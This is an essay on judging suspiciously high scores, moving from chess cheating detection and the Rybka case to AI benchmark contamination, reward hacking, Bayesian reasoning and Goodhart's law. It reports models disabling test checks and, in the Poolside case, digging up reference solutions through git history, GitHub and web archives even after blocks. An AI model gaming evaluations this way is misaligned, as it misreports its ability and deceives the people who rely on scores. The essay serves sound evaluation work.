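# Whether "too good to be true" still works as a warning when AI performance is superhuman

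## What the "too good to be true" test assumes

The too-good-to-be-true test is a rule of thumb for spotting fraud and error. A result is suspect if it lies outside the feasible range, which is the span of results that honest performers of a given kind can reach on a task. Teachers apply the test to a weak pupil's flawless exam, and auditors apply it to an investment fund that never has a bad month. A result outside the range does not by itself prove fraud or error, but it gives an investigator a reason to look closer.

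Data analysts know the same rule as Twyman's law, after the media and market researcher Tony Twyman: "Any figure that looks interesting or different is usually wrong." The reasoning is that measurement errors are usually more common than real changes of the same size. If a software company's user count doubles overnight, a logging fault is a more likely cause than a real doubling. The law also covers cheating. Investigators have often found fraud behind unusually large jumps in schools' test scores.

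The test depends on three conditions. The investigator has to know the range of feasible results, which in practice means having records of many honest performers on the same task. Honest results outside that range have to be rare, because otherwise most alarms are false. And someone needs enough access and skill to find out how a flagged result came about. Competitive chess between humans meets all three conditions unusually well.

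### Screening human chess players

Chess engines, which are programs that play and analyse chess, surpassed human players long ago. In the Los Angeles Times' *A top expert on chess cheating explains how AI has transformed human play* (2022), Kenneth Regan, a computer scientist at the University at Buffalo and an international master, remarked that ordinary code on a smartphone can beat any human, including Magnus Carlsen. A player who secretly consults a phone therefore gains a large advantage but also leaves evidence, because the moves match an engine's choices more often than the player's own strength would explain.

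Regan built the best-known method for measuring that excess. It starts from the Elo rating, a number that summarises a player's past results. A player rated 200 points above an opponent should score about 75% against them. *Prof. Regan's statistical system* (Regan, 2025), an article for tournament arbiters, gives the rates at which honest players pick the engine's preferred move. The rate is about 50% for a player rated near 2100, and the expected figure ranges only from 39% for club players rated 1400 to 61% for the world elite at 2800.

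Players have good and bad weeks, so the method also needs a measure of how far luck can carry someone. That measure is the z-score:

z = (observed result − expected result) ÷ standard deviation

The standard deviation is the typical size of a chance departure from the expected result. For 100 flips of a fair coin, the expected number of heads is 50 and the standard deviation is √(100 × ½ × ½) = 5. Suppose each move of a 2100-rated player is like one of those flips, with a 50% chance of matching the engine. If the player matches on 61 of 100 moves, the average for the elite, the result is z = (61 − 50) ÷ 5 = 2.2 standard deviations above expected, which is unusual but well within what luck produces. With 65 matches, z is 3, and chance alone produces a result that high about once in 750 tries. The number of moves matters as much as the percentage. A 60% match rate over 100 moves gives z = 2.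 Over 400 moves, the same rate gives 240 matches against an expected 200, and the standard deviation is 10, so z = 4. Chance produces a result that high about once in 32,000 tries.

Some chess positions have only one sensible move, so choosing moves is not really like flipping coins. The screening stage of Regan's system roughly adjusts for this, then puts every player on the coin-flip scale, with an expected score of 50 and a standard deviation of 5. By convention, Regan treats a score under 60 as completely normal. A score above 70 should come up once in 30,000 honest performances, but official tournaments generate close to 100,000 player records a year, so about three honest players a year should score that high. In 2023 his screening found a 75 from a player rated in the 1400s who finished with only 4 points from 9 games. A bell curve predicts a 75 about once in 3.5 million performances.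 Either raw scores vary more than the curve predicts, or this player had help and still did poorly.

Because the screening is so rough, Regan withholds judgment until he has run a slower full test, which takes hours of computing per game. *Cheating Detection and Player Estimation* (Regan, 2024) describes the model behind it. An engine first assigns a value to every legal move in a position. The model then combines those values with the player's rating to estimate how likely the player is to choose each move. Regan fitted the model to in-person games from 2010 to 2019 between players of nearly equal rating. The most common result of a full test is an innocent explanation, that the player faced more forcing positions than usual. The expected number of matches then rises, and the z-score drops back to normal.

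Even on the full test, Regan accepts a judgment of cheating from statistics alone only at a z-score of around 5. A score of 2.5 counts as strong support when arbiters already have other evidence, such as a hidden phone. Regan estimates that between 1 in 5,000 and 1 in 10,000 players cheat in person, compared with between 1 in 50 and 1 in 200 online, so a given z-score is much weaker evidence of cheating in person.

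The method misses cheating that stays inside the feasible range. The Los Angeles Times noted that some top players need an engine's advice on only a move or two at a critical moment to win. In a long game, two more moves that match the engine's hardly change the count. When Carlsen cast suspicion on the grandmaster Hans Niemann in 2022, the organisers of the St. Louis tournament asked Regan to examine Niemann's recent play. TIME reported that Regan found it within the range expected for Niemann's rating but did not treat that as an exoneration.

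### Chess engines and the Rybka case

None of this helps with a suspicious chess engine. Regan's slides *Fraught Issues in Statistical Chess Cheating Detection* list the engine Stockfish 16 at 3544 and its rivals Torch and Komodo Dragon at 3531 and 3529. These ratings are only roughly comparable with human ones, but if they were directly comparable, Stockfish should score about 98.6% against a human rated 2800. Every serious engine, honest or not, plays beyond the human range, so screening would flag them all, and being flagged would not help identify the dishonest ones.

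The offence is also different, because an engine cannot cheat by consulting an engine, but its author can cheat by entering another programmer's work as their own. Tournament Rule 2 of the International Computer Games Association (ICGA), which runs the World Computer Chess Championship, required each program to be the original work of its developers, who had to name the source of any borrowed code. Comparing moves was still of some use under that rule, because a program that plays nearly all the same moves as another may be a copy of it. The comparison measures how similar the two programs' moves are, not how well either program plays.

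The rule's most famous case concerned Rybka, an engine by Vasik Rajlich that won the championship every year from 2007 to 2010. Its rise looked too good to be true. *Plagiarism in Game Programming Competitions*, by van den Herik, Plaat and colleagues, quotes the investigators' report that Rybka's rating went from about 2064 to 2919 in little over a year, when programs past their first year had historically gained at most 50 to 100 points annually. During that time, in 2005, the programmer Fabien Letouzey published the source code of his strong engine Fruit. Rajlich could have gained the 855 points by copying Fruit's code or by studying its published ideas and writing new code around them, which is ordinary practice among programmers, so the size of the jump could not establish which he had done. He had said openly that he read through Fruit's source and "took many things".

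To decide between those explanations, the ICGA's panel had to look inside the program. It did not have Rybka's source code, so it worked backwards from the executable files that users run. It concentrated on the evaluation function, which scores a position. According to the panel, nearly all of Rybka's evaluation derived from Fruit, including identical formulas for valuing most pieces by the square they stand on. The panel put Rybka's evaluation 7.5 standard deviations away from those of other programs. In an earlier version of Rybka, it also found hundreds of lines that appeared to come from another engine, Crafty, including code that no longer served any purpose. An independent author has little reason to reproduce such dead code, so it is better evidence of copying than a shared formula.

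Sixteen panel members voted that Rajlich had broken the rule, and none voted against. Levy (2011), the ICGA's president, announced the verdict in *Rybka Disqualified and Banned from World Computer Chess Championships*. The association annulled Rybka's titles, demanded the prize money back and banned Rajlich for life. According to Levy, Rajlich's only defence during the investigation was an e-mail of 13 May 2011 claiming that Rybka contained no game-playing code written by others, apart from standard exceptions.

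Søren Riis, a computer scientist who also moderated the Rybka forum, disputed the ruling's central finding in a series of articles. *A Gross Miscarriage of Justice in Computer Chess (part three)* disputes that the two evaluations matched as the panel claimed. Riis also argued more broadly that two programs built on similar concepts will inevitably contain similar code, even if nobody copies a line. Watkins (2013) wrote a detailed rebuttal for the ICGA. Riis further objected that fewer than half of the 34 panel members had voted guilty and that many of the programmers who had asked for the investigation were Rybka's direct competitors. Van den Herik and colleagues answer that voting was optional and that a rival's complaint can still be true. Most of the people best able to follow up the alarm had a stake in the answer. Levy co-wrote that reply, van den Herik sat on the ICGA's board, and Robert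 Hyatt, who wrote Crafty, was one of the three people who ran the investigation.

Rajlich's side then complained to the Ethics Commission of the international chess federation, FIDE. As quoted in the blog post *The Rybka* (2015), the commission found that the ICGA had imposed a lifetime ban without a clear basis in its statutes and without sufficient procedural guarantees, and it sanctioned the association with a warning. The extracts that the complainants were free to publish cover the penalty and the procedure but not the finding about the code. The evidence of derivation is therefore considerably stronger than the case for how the ICGA punished it. The ICGA has since rewritten Rule 2, and developers must now keep their source code for at least a year after a championship so that officials can inspect it.

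### Startling scores from AI systems

Many AI systems now raise the problem that chess engines raised. A system is superhuman at a task when it does better than the best human experts, even if, like a chess engine, it can do nothing else. Developers usually report a system's ability as a score on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring method. The score also depends on the harness, the software that gives a model tools, memory and instructions during the test. The same model can score quite differently in two harnesses, so a startling score reflects both the model and the harness.

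A score that seems too good to be true has three possible explanations: the system has the ability, it saw the answers beforehand, or it exploited the way the test is scored. More than one can apply. If a capable system has seen a tenth of the questions, its score partly reflects its ability.

Exposure to the answers is called contamination. In its classic form, the benchmark's questions and answers are in the model's training data. Reiter, in *Do LLMs cheat on benchmarks*, describes a newer form, in which a model with internet access finds the test material by searching during the test. Developers used to guard against leaks by writing questions after a model's training data ended, but this doesn't work if the questions are published online and the model can search for them.

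Reward hacking means raising a score by exploiting how the test computes it, or by breaking the task's rules, without doing the intended task. Coding benchmarks often mark a program by running short automatic checks on its output, and some models have learned to keep those checks from running, so that none can fail. This doesn't require a dishonest motive. Reiter argues that a learning system searches for whatever raises its reward and does not distinguish a solution from what people would call cheating. Investigators therefore lose a cue they rely on in cases involving people, where they can usually ask who stood to gain and whether the person knew better.

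In Reiter's view, the people who publish scores have motives that discourage checking. Academics gain more from a good result than from running careful experiments to support it. Companies have noticed that their valuations rise with good benchmark scores and do not fall when an obscure researcher questions those scores. Reiter recommends measuring the effect on real users instead. This is sound but slow, and someone deciding today whether to believe a score seldom has such a study.

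Superhuman performance strains every condition of the too-good-to-be-true test. At superhuman levels, there is no population of honest performers from which to learn the feasible range, only earlier AI systems that newer ones keep overtaking. When real progress is fast, honest outliers are no longer rare. This also weakens Twyman's law, which relies on errors outnumbering real changes of the same size. Suspicious results are harder to investigate too. Chess arbiters can search a player for a phone, but few people may be competent to judge work that surpasses the experts. A superhuman score can still be false, but its height alone is no longer evidence either way.

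The three explanations for a high score predict different results on further tests. Real ability should carry over to new tasks of the same kind. A score that comes from leaked answers should fall on questions the system cannot have seen, and one that comes from a scoring trick should fall once the testers fix the scoring.

It makes sense to take the checks roughly in order of the access they require. An outsider with only the published number can estimate how common real leaps are compared with false ones, compare the score with the system's other results and the trend of earlier systems, and ask whether it passes a limit that no honest system could exceed, such as one set by mistakes in the answer key. Checking for contamination takes fresh questions or some knowledge of the training data. Checking for reward hacking usually takes the scoring code and a record of what the system did. Specialists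 can then sometimes compare the work itself with nature, as they did with the protein structures that AlphaFold2 predicted for the CASP14 contest in 2020. The last and hardest cases are high-stakes work that nobody can readily check and systems whose startling result is a safety record without a single failure.

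## Working out how much suspicion a high score deserves

### Bayes' rule in odds form

Bayes' rule is the standard way to revise a probability given new evidence. For a suspicious score, it combines how common cheating is overall with how much more often cheats reach that score than honest performers do. For an AI system, cheating here means contamination or reward hacking.

The rule is simplest with odds, which divide the chance that something is true by the chance that it is false. A 1% chance of cheating is odds of 1 to 99. The rule is then a single multiplication:

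odds of cheating after the score = odds before × (chance that a cheat reaches the score ÷ chance that an honest performer reaches it)

The fraction in brackets is the likelihood ratio. Converting odds to a probability means dividing the odds by one plus the odds. In each of the three invented cases below, a cheat reaches the score half the time.

| Invented case | Chance of cheating before the score | Honest chance of the score | Chance of cheating after the score |
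|---|---|---|---|
| Human candidate | 1% | 0.1% | about 83% |
| AI system, cheating rare | 1% | 30% | about 1.7% |
| AI system, cheating common | 50% | 30% | 62.5% |

For the human candidate, the likelihood ratio is 0.5 ÷ 0.001 = 500. Multiplying odds of 1 to 99 by 500 gives about 5 to 1, or 83%, so a candidate nobody suspected becomes a probable cheat on the score alone. An honest AI system reaches the score fairly often, so the likelihood ratio for the AI is only 0.5 ÷ 0.3, or about 1.7. That raises a 1% suspicion to 1.7% and a 50% suspicion to 62.5%, most of which was there before the score.

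A cheating system can reach a given score at most 100% of the time, so the likelihood ratio cannot exceed 1 divided by the chance that an honest system reaches it. If honest systems reach a score 30% of the time, the score can multiply the odds of cheating by at most 3.3. An evaluator therefore learns more from how often systems of this kind cheat, which auditors can estimate by reading recorded runs, than from the score itself.

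The same arithmetic fits Regan's caution about chess. If a cheat reaches a z-score of 4 half the time and an honest player reaches it once in 32,000 tries, the likelihood ratio is about 16,000. If 1 player in 10,000 cheats in person and 1 in 100 cheats online, the probability that a player with that score cheated is only about 60% in person but more than 99% online. In-person play needs a z-score of 5 to exceed 99%.

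### The highest score among many

The chance of getting a high score honestly also depends on how many attempts were made before one was published. Chatbot Arena is a website that rates chatbots by having users compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found that the site let a few companies test many model variants privately and publish only the best. They counted 27 private variants from Meta in the run-up to its Llama 4 release. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which enters its own models on the site, and they disclose this.

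If 27 variants were equally good and the errors in their ratings were independent, the highest rating would be about two standard errors too high. A standard error is the typical size of a chance error in a measured average. Real variants differ in ability, so choosing the highest-rated one also selects partly for ability.

This greatly changes the Bayesian calculation. Suppose one honest attempt has a 0.1% chance of reaching a score, as for the human candidate above, but the developer makes 27 independent attempts and reports the best. The chance of reaching the score honestly is now 1 − 0.999²⁷, or about 2.7%. With a 1% prior chance of cheating, the probability of cheating given the score falls from 83% to at most 27%, even if a cheat is certain to reach the score in 27 attempts. An evaluator who doesn't know about the 26 unpublished attempts will be far too suspicious of cheating and too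 impressed by the system.

Selection inflates the top score even when every developer submits one model, because someone always ranks the entries and reports the winner. Statisticians call this the winner's curse. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, estimated its size on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 software engineering tasks, using a snapshot of 173 entries. They drew 268 tasks at random, with repeats allowed, ranked all the models on that sample, and measured how much higher the winner scored on the sample than on the full benchmark. They averaged this excess over 5,000 draws and scaled it down, because scores on 268 tasks are noisier than scores on 500.

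The two tied leaders had scored 79.2%, and the correction lowered that by 0.9 points. That is a small change, but 7 of the 13 increases in the top score during 2025 were smaller. Across 14 benchmarks, the correction for the leader ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points. Xu and colleagues also checked the method by ranking models on half the tasks and rescoring them on the other half. The correction reduced the average error in the winner's score from 2.38 points to 0.73.

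The winner's curse can explain a narrow lead but not a very large one. For a model that solves 79% of 500 tasks, one standard error is √(0.79 × 0.21 ÷ 500), or about 1.8 points. A sudden gain of 20 points would be about 11 standard errors. No plausible number of private attempts would make that much luck likely, so something other than the draw of tasks has to explain the gain.

### When more agreement lowers confidence

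Adding questions to a test averages out luck, but not a fault in the test itself. In *Too good to be true*, Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016) studied tests with a small chance of a hidden failure that affects all the results at once. In one example, a police line-up, they draw on earlier experiments to assume that in a sound line-up a witness picks out a guilty suspect 52% of the time and an innocent one 13% of the time. They also assume that 1 line-up in 100 is faulty, perhaps because the suspect looks conspicuous or the staff steer witnesses towards him. In a faulty line-up, each witness picks the suspect 90% of the time whether he is guilty or not.

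Suppose that guilt and innocence are equally likely at the start and that *n* witnesses all pick the suspect. The model compares two quantities:

guilty: G = 0.99 × 0.52ⁿ + 0.01 × 0.9ⁿ

innocent: I = 0.99 × 0.13ⁿ + 0.01 × 0.9ⁿ

The probability of guilt is G ÷ (G + I). It is 79% after one witness, peaks at 94% after three, then drops to 88% after five and 59% after ten. Ten witnesses would all pick a guilty man only about 0.14% of the time at a sound line-up, but they would agree about 35% of the time at a faulty one. Unanimous identification by ten witnesses therefore points to a faulty line-up, where their choices carry no information about guilt. Gunn and colleagues found that even if only 1 line-up in 10,000 is faulty, confidence peaks at five witnesses, and ten in agreement are weaker evidence than three.

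The paper connects this with a rule of ancient Jewish law. The Sanhedrin, a court that tried capital cases with 23 judges, acquitted a defendant if every judge voted to convict. The paper recommends that anyone who accepts a conclusion above some level of agreement also set an upper limit, beyond which agreement counts as a sign of failure.

An upper limit on believable scores works only if genuine results contain mistakes. For example, suppose an invented benchmark has a 1% chance of a scoring fault that passes 99% of answers, right or wrong. A weak system solves 40% of the tasks and a strong one solves 80%, and the system being tested is equally likely to be either. If it passes all 20 of 20 tasks, there is about a 59% chance that the scoring is faulty, because a strong system would get a perfect score only about 1% of the time with working scoring. The probability that the system is strong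 is then only about 71%.

Now suppose the strong system is superhuman and solves 99% of the tasks on a sound benchmark. The perfect run no longer suggests a fault, and confidence that the system is strong levels off at 99%. More questions on the same benchmark can't raise it further, because a weak system on a faulty benchmark would also produce a perfect run. As with Bayes' rule above, the answer depends on how common faults are. If the chance of a fault is 30% instead of 1%, confidence levels off at 77%. Only a different test, with different possible faults, can raise confidence above these limits.

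### When an extreme score reflects ability and when it reflects error

In the line-up model, the fault is either present or absent. Real errors come in all sizes, and a score often mixes some ability with some error. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, analysed that mixture. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Their main subject is training language models on imperfect ratings, but two of their theorems apply to anyone looking at an unusually high score. They write:

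U = V + X

Here U is the measured score, V is the true value and X is the error. The question is how much of a very high U comes from V.

The answer depends on the tails of the two distributions, meaning how quickly extreme values become rare. A normal distribution, or bell curve, has light tails, so values far from the average are extremely rare. In a heavy-tailed distribution, the chance of an extreme value falls more slowly than exponentially, so very large values occasionally occur. Wealth and earthquake death tolls are examples.

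Suppose V and X are independent and standard normal, and their sum, the measured score, is 10. The relative likelihood of a value x is e^(−x²/2), so V = 5 and X = 5 together have a likelihood of e^(−25), while a split of 10 and 0, in either order, has a likelihood of e^(−50). The even split is about 70 billion times as likely. In this case, a high score usually means that the system is good and was also lucky.

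The blog post *When is Goodhart catastrophic*, which preceded the paper, uses a heavier tail, e^(−√x), for illustration. If both distributions have this tail, the even split has a likelihood of e^(−4.47) and the one-sided split e^(−3.16), so the one-sided split is almost four times as likely. The score then probably consists almost entirely of ability or almost entirely of error.

If only one of ability and error has a heavy tail, that one accounts for nearly all of an extreme score. For example, if ability is normally distributed and error is heavy-tailed, a score of 10 is almost certainly due to error. If the distributions are swapped, it is almost certainly due to ability.

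Kwa and colleagues prove precise versions of this. Suppose that V and X are independent, that V has a finite average, and that X is subexponential. Subexponential is slightly stronger than heavy-tailed and means, roughly, that when two draws add up to something huge, one of them did nearly all the work. Suppose also that the tail of V is lighter than the tail of X by more than a factor of t, where t is the size of the score. (Formally, tᵖ × P(V > t) ÷ P(X > t) goes to 0 for some p > 1.) Then, as t grows,

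E[V | X + V ≥ t] → E[V]

As t rises, the expected true value of a system that scores above t falls back to the average for all systems, so an enormous score carries no information about ability. The companion theorem covers very light-tailed error X, such as normal error, where P(X > t + 1) ÷ P(X > t) goes to 0. If the true value V has no upper limit and the other assumptions hold, the expected true value grows without bound as the score rises.

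Belief can also rise with the score and then fall. Neyman, in *How much do you believe your results*, simulated thousands of medical trials in which each treatment's true quality came from a standard normal distribution. When the noise had the same spread as quality, the best guess was half the measured result, so a result of 4 suggested a true quality of 2. He then supposed that most trials were moderately noisy, a few were extremely noisy, and nobody knew which were which. The best guess now peaked at 0.57, for a measured result of about 2.8, then fell. A result of 6 was less convincing than a result of 2.8 because it was more likely to have come from an extremely noisy trial.

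Software companies see the same effect when they test a change on some of their users. Cunningham (2024), in *Too Much Good News is Bad News*, observes that a measured improvement of 2%, with a margin of error of 1%, is persuasive, while an improvement of 50% with the same margin suggests that someone set up the experiment wrongly. Sampling noise is normally distributed, but mistakes in running the experiment have much fatter tails, so at 50% a mistake is the more likely explanation. Cunningham traces the idea to a 1961 paper by Bruno de Finetti. O'Hagan and Pericchi, in *Bayesian heavy-tailed models and conflict resolution*, review formal proofs that, when distributions have heavy tails, a source of information that conflicts sharply with the rest can lose all its influence.

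AI benchmarks have both kinds of error. Error from the choice of tasks is light-tailed, as the 1.8-point standard error above suggests. Error from leaks and scoring loopholes is plausibly heavy-tailed, because an exploit that works on one task may work on hundreds. The too-good-to-be-true test assumes that ability is light-tailed, as it is for human candidates, so an extreme result points to error. But AI systems may sometimes make very large real gains too. If ability and error both have heavy tails, an extreme score probably comes almost entirely from one or the other, and an evaluator who attributes half of it to each will usually be wrong.

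*Catastrophic Goodhart* measures only reward models, which are programs that learn to predict how people would rate a text. Kwa and colleagues used one, Starling 7B-alpha, to score 16,000 generated texts, and the scores looked roughly normal. They also searched for texts that would score unusually high, but the scores they found were modest. This is evidence that the error in these ratings is light-tailed, but the models were small, and the search covered a tiny part of the possible texts. We can infer little from it about coding benchmarks, where a single trick can pass every check.

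The theorems describe scores with no upper limit, but a percentage cannot exceed 100. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that a bounded quantity cannot be strictly heavy-tailed, but they treat it as heavy-tailed in practice if it can reach large enough values and a heavy-tailed curve fits it well. The results are therefore a better guide to open-ended measures, such as chess ratings or time horizons (the length of task a system can complete), than to a benchmark where many systems score near 100%.

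### Whether error is independent of ability

Both theorems assume that X and V are independent, so a system's ability does not help predict the size of its error. Kwa and colleagues write that this assumption "seems to be violated in practice". It is a fair approximation for error from the random choice of a benchmark's tasks, except near the extremes of the scale, but not for error from leaks and loopholes. A system that truly solves 95% of the tasks can gain at most 5 points from a loophole, while one that truly solves 20% can gain up to 80. However, a more capable system may also be better at finding loopholes, which would tend to increase its error.

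Dependence does little harm when ability and error are both normal. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, worked out the share of a very high score that ability accounts for:

(a + c) ÷ (a + b + 2c)

Here a is the variance of ability, b is the variance of error and c is their covariance, which is positive when large errors tend to accompany high ability. If a = 4, b = 1, and ability and error are independent, ability accounts for 80% of an extreme score. The share falls to 71% if c = 1 and rises to 100% if c = −1. In all three cases, higher scores still indicate higher ability.

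Majka and El-Mhamdi also analysed heavy-tailed errors that are large mainly where the true value is low. With one choice of settings, the average true value is 1 overall, about 0.14 among cases that score above 10, and less than 0.003 among those above 20. A very high score is then evidence of unusually low ability. An AI benchmark could behave this way if only systems that cannot do the tasks use the loophole. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, likewise found that a score can become negatively correlated with what it measures when its errors follow a power law, a common kind of heavy tail.

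Light-tailed errors can also make high scores misleading if the errors depend on ability. In a counterexample from Kwa and colleagues, ability is standard normal, and the test is perfectly accurate for systems more than one standard deviation from the average. For systems nearer the middle, the error is normal with a variance of 4. The test is more accurate overall than one with that error for every system, but a score of 6 or more is over a million times as likely to come from a middling system with a large error as from a system whose ability is that high.

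Nobody can infer these dependencies from the score. A commenter on *When is Goodhart catastrophic* suggested that a smart expert can usually judge a research proposal well, but could fail completely if the proposal contained superhumanly clever manipulation. The error would be nothing like random noise, and the expert's past accuracy on ordinary proposals would not reveal it.

### Estimating the honest chance for an unprecedented system

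The 30% in the invented AI cases is the least well-supported number in the calculation. Without records of honest performers at that level, an evaluator can reasonably object that any probability of an honest success is a guess.

A rough range is often enough to act on. Suppose the evaluator thinks an honest system has between a 5% and a 90% chance of reaching the score, and a cheating system has a 50% chance. If 1% of such systems cheat, the chance that one with that score cheated is between 0.6% and 9%. If half of them cheat, it is between 36% and 91%. The second range is entirely above the first, even though the estimate for honest systems varies 18-fold, so the evaluator can tell which result to investigate first.

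It also helps to calculate how likely an honest system would have to be to reach this score for cheating and honesty to be equally likely. This break-even chance is a cheating system's chance of reaching the score multiplied by the prior odds of cheating. With a 1% prior and a 50% chance that a cheating system reaches the score, it is 0.5 ÷ 99, or about 0.5%. The evaluator then only has to judge whether an honest system would reach the score more or less often than 1 time in 200. The evaluator can often judge this from the trend of earlier systems, even when the trend is too rough to give an exact probability.

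This reply fails when the honest chance is too uncertain. If it could be anything from 0.01% to 50%, a 1% prior leads to a suspicion anywhere from 98% down to 1%, so the calculation gives no useful answer and the objection is correct for that score. It is better to write the range down before the test, because someone who chooses the honest chance after seeing the result can get any answer they like.

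Further evidence can narrow even a wide range, because each new result multiplies the odds again. Suppose cheating systems pass a follow-up check 5% of the time and honest ones pass it 90% of the time. A pass then multiplies the odds of cheating by 0.05 ÷ 0.9, or about 0.056. A suspicion of 91% falls to 36% after one pass, and to about 3% after a pass on a second, equally good check, provided the two checks fail independently. If the same leak or loophole could defeat both, the second pass adds little.

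## Comparing a score with the system's other results and with the trend

When nobody knows what honest performers can reach, an evaluator can judge a score against other AI results. New systems have usually improved on old ones at a fairly steady rate, and a system that is good at one kind of task is usually good at related ones. Evaluators can use these two patterns to estimate a range for the next score, which can replace the human range in the too-good-to-be-true test. But this range is based on far fewer cases than the human one, and it changes with every new release.

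### METR's time horizon

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures a system's ability by its time horizon. This is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that the system completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Professionals attempt most of them, and the average time of their successful attempts sets a task's length. An AI system attempts each task in six separate runs. Reviewers check suspicious runs for reward hacking before METR finalizes the scores.

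METR fits a curve to each system's successes and failures. A METR note of March 2026 gives the formula:

p = σ(β × (log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−x))

Here p is the chance of success, t is the length of the task, h is the system's time horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If β is 1 and the logarithms are natural, the odds of success are h ÷ t. A system with a four-hour horizon then has odds of 4 to 1 (an 80% chance) on a one-hour task and 1 to 4 (a 20% chance) on a 16-hour task.

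The trend supplies the horizon to expect from the next leading system. If horizons double every d days, then after n days

expected h = latest h × 2^(n ÷ d)

In January 2026, METR enlarged its set of tasks from 170 to 228 and estimated the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, a model from November 2025, at 320 minutes. The horizon's doubling time was 196 days in data since 2019, 131 days in data since 2023, and 89 days in data since 2024. At those rates, the horizon half a year after Opus 4.5 would be about 10, 14 or 22 hours, so the choice of starting year alone more than doubles the expected result. The forecast also depends on the kind of curve. The blog post *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fits four kinds to the same data about equally well, and their forecasts diverge widely.

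The measurements are uncertain too. The confidence interval for Opus 4.5 ran from 170 to 729 minutes, and the change of tasks raised the estimate for an unchanged model, OpenAI's GPT-5, by 55%, from 138 to 214 minutes. METR had human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and it now warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. The expected range is therefore vaguest for the most capable systems, although METR relied on the trend for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol instead of the measured horizon, which it did not consider robust.

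### Epoch's Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index covers a wider range of tasks. The research organisation Epoch AI calculates it from scores on 41 benchmarks, as of June 2026. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method, which assumes that

score = σ(α × (C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α sets how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. Ho and colleagues found the values that best reproduced 1,324 known scores, from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Few models have been tested on every benchmark, but enough of them have some benchmarks in common to place old, easy benchmarks and new, hard ones on a single scale.

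Epoch AI scales its index so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. According to Epoch AI, the highest score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 reached 162.5 in June 2026. At that rate, the highest score would have been about 166 by early September, when OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra.

That number gives an expected score on any benchmark whose curve is known. Suppose a benchmark has a difficulty of 160 and an α of 0.1 per index point. Fable 5 should score about 56%, and a model at 166 should score about 65%. A score of 90% would require an index of about 182, which the trend would not reach for another 14 months. It is more informative to state the surprise in months ahead of trend than in percentage points, because ten points can be a much larger step on one benchmark than on another.

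The predictions are good but not precise. On benchmarks with more than 25 scores, they accounted for an average of 71% of the variation in scores. Ho and colleagues also found that their capability estimates track METR's time horizons. Their conversion formula gives GPT-5 a horizon of about 181 minutes, between METR's two measurements.

Some of the prediction errors follow a pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored higher than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, the coding benchmark. On GeoBench, which uses images, several Claude models scored lower than predicted and Google's Gemini models scored higher. Ho and colleagues take this as weak evidence that the companies optimise for different skills. An evaluator should therefore expect a model that specialises in coding to score above the general prediction on code, and should compare a new model with the same company's earlier ones as well as with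 the index.

### A weekend's gain at Poolside

Poolside, a company that builds AI models for programming, found a score that was out of line with both the model's other results and the trend. In May 2026, Adams, Patankar and Martin reported in *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking* that a version of Poolside's Laguna M.1 model had gained about 20 points on SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark of real software problems, over one weekend of training. Its new score of roughly 64% would have put it at the top of the public leaderboard, above much larger models. Its scores on other benchmarks did not show the same jump, and the team immediately suspected a reward hack.

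Each task gave the model a copy of a real software project from before a particular problem was fixed. The team soon found that the copy still contained the project's git history, a record of every change to the code, which continued past the date of the fix. The model had searched the history, found the reference solution and used it.

Poolside removed the later history and kept reading runs, which showed that the history was only the easiest of several routes to the answer. Models also tried to download the finished project from GitHub, the website that hosts it. When the team blocked GitHub, the models searched web archives and the online libraries that distribute finished software. Adams and colleagues found similar behaviour in other companies' systems, and concluded that redesigning a benchmark cannot stop it while the model has internet access. They do not report what the model scored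 after the fixes, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the 20 points was real improvement.

The comparison worked at Poolside because the hack had raised one score but not the others, which was partly luck. Adams and colleagues found the same unpruned history in another coding benchmark, Multi-SWE-bench, and a smaller leak of the same kind in SWE-bench Multilingual. A model that had learned to exploit all three would have improved on all of them at once, which would have looked like real ability. Agreement between scores is weak evidence of ability if one fault could have raised them all. A better comparison for a coding score is a test whose problems do not come from public projects and whose answers are not online.

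### Large jumps that were real

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games without instructions. A player has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things, and the score depends on how many actions the player needs compared with people. When the nonprofit ARC Prize launched it in March 2026, the best AI system scored about 0.5%. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported a score of 62.7% for Astra on the Standard harness, the one that allows like-for-like comparison.

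Comparing that result with a trend would have flagged it. Expressed as odds, the score rose from about 1:199 to about 1.7:1, a factor of more than 300. The Epoch trend predicted a gain of about 7 index points over the same six months. If ARC-AGI-3 followed the index's curve, each point would have had to multiply the odds by about 2.3, compared with 1.1 on the invented benchmark above.

But nobody could have known the curve for ARC-AGI-3 in advance, because while every model scores near zero, the data do not show how steeply scores will rise once models begin to succeed. Ho and colleagues warn that, for this reason, their method probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks. A large jump on a new benchmark is therefore weaker grounds for suspicion than the same jump on one where dozens of models have already scored between 20% and 80%.

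ARC Prize also had evidence of how Astra played, because it ran the test itself on games that it does not fully publish and studied the replays. Astra kept compact notes on where objects were, how they interacted and which moves it planned next, as one would expect if it was working the games out. In a second harness, it used fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of levels. The notes are better evidence that it worked the games out, because leaked solutions could also produce such efficient play.

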